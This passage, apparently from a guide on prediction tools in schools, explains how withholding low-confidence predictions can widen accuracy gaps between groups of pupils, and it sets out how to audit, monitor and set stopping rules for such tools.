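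In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In one task, a model predicted whether one sentence followed from another. Withholding half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% in the next lowest, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the lowest group fell as more predictions were withheld, because the model's most confident predictions about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

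They trace these confident errors to shortcuts in the training data. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It may then predict with high confidence that a patient with fluid but no tube is healthy, though this patient still needs treatment. Raising the confidence threshold does not remove these errors, so they make up a larger share of the remaining predictions.

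Jones and colleagues largely avoided this by first training models to be about equally accurate for every group. Withholding predictions then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and a school may not have this data or may be unable to share it.

Later work on education has found other kinds of inequality. In the 2025 test on Eedi's maths data, models set aside the smallest share of predictions for the weakest pupils. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues found that an 80% graduation rate went with a DEWS score of about 35 for White pupils but about 60 for other pupils. A school that worked up from the lowest score would have reached the White pupils at 35 before the other pupils at 60, although both were equally likely to graduate. Scores were better calibrated for the non-White pupils, so someone who compared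 only calibration might have concluded that DEWS favoured them.

A school should calculate coverage, missed pupils and false alarms separately for each group, and check whether pupils with the same score have similar results across groups. Whether lower coverage disadvantages a group depends on the fallback. Recent arrivals, for example, get more attention than other pupils if a teacher reviews every withheld case, but less if the tool leaves those cases off the list.

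A school's audit should include extra cases from small groups of pupils. If a group makes up 5% of pupils, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Finding no errors among those 15 shows only that the group's error rate is probably below 18%.

### Monitoring after launch

Four measures are easy to collect every week or term, but a change in any of them has more than one possible explanation. One is the override rate, the share of displayed predictions that staff reject.

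| Measure | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share withheld | Missing data, or pupils unlike earlier ones | Fuller records, or an overconfident model |
| Override rate | Worse predictions, or staff who trust them less | Better predictions, or staff who approve without looking |
| Response time | Too many alerts, or absent staff | Easier cases, or staff who click through them |
| Alert precision | Better predictions, more failing pupils, or less effective help | Worse predictions, fewer failing pupils, or more effective help |

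Reading the measures together rules out some explanations. If response times and overrides fall in the same month, staff may have stopped reading the cases. The school can check by asking a second teacher to judge a random sample of the approved cases without seeing the predictions. If the number of pupils whose predictions are withheld at Dana's school jumps from 20 to 60 in one week, the most likely cause is a broken data feed, because the pupils can't have changed that quickly.

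Precision needs the most caution because it also changes with the base rate. If better teaching means fewer pupils fail, precision drops even though the tool has not changed.

Schools and exam boards benefit from deciding in advance what audit result would make them stop. If a board tolerates an error rate of 1%, it should expect about three errors in an audit of 300 accepted marks. At that rate, only about 3% of such audits would find seven or more errors, so seven is a reasonable point at which to suspend automatic marking and investigate.

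An update to the model makes the earlier audits out of date, even if the threshold stays at 70%, because the new version may assign low confidence to different cases, as happened in Texas. A school should test the new version on past records and run it alongside the old one for a few weeks before teachers see its predictions.
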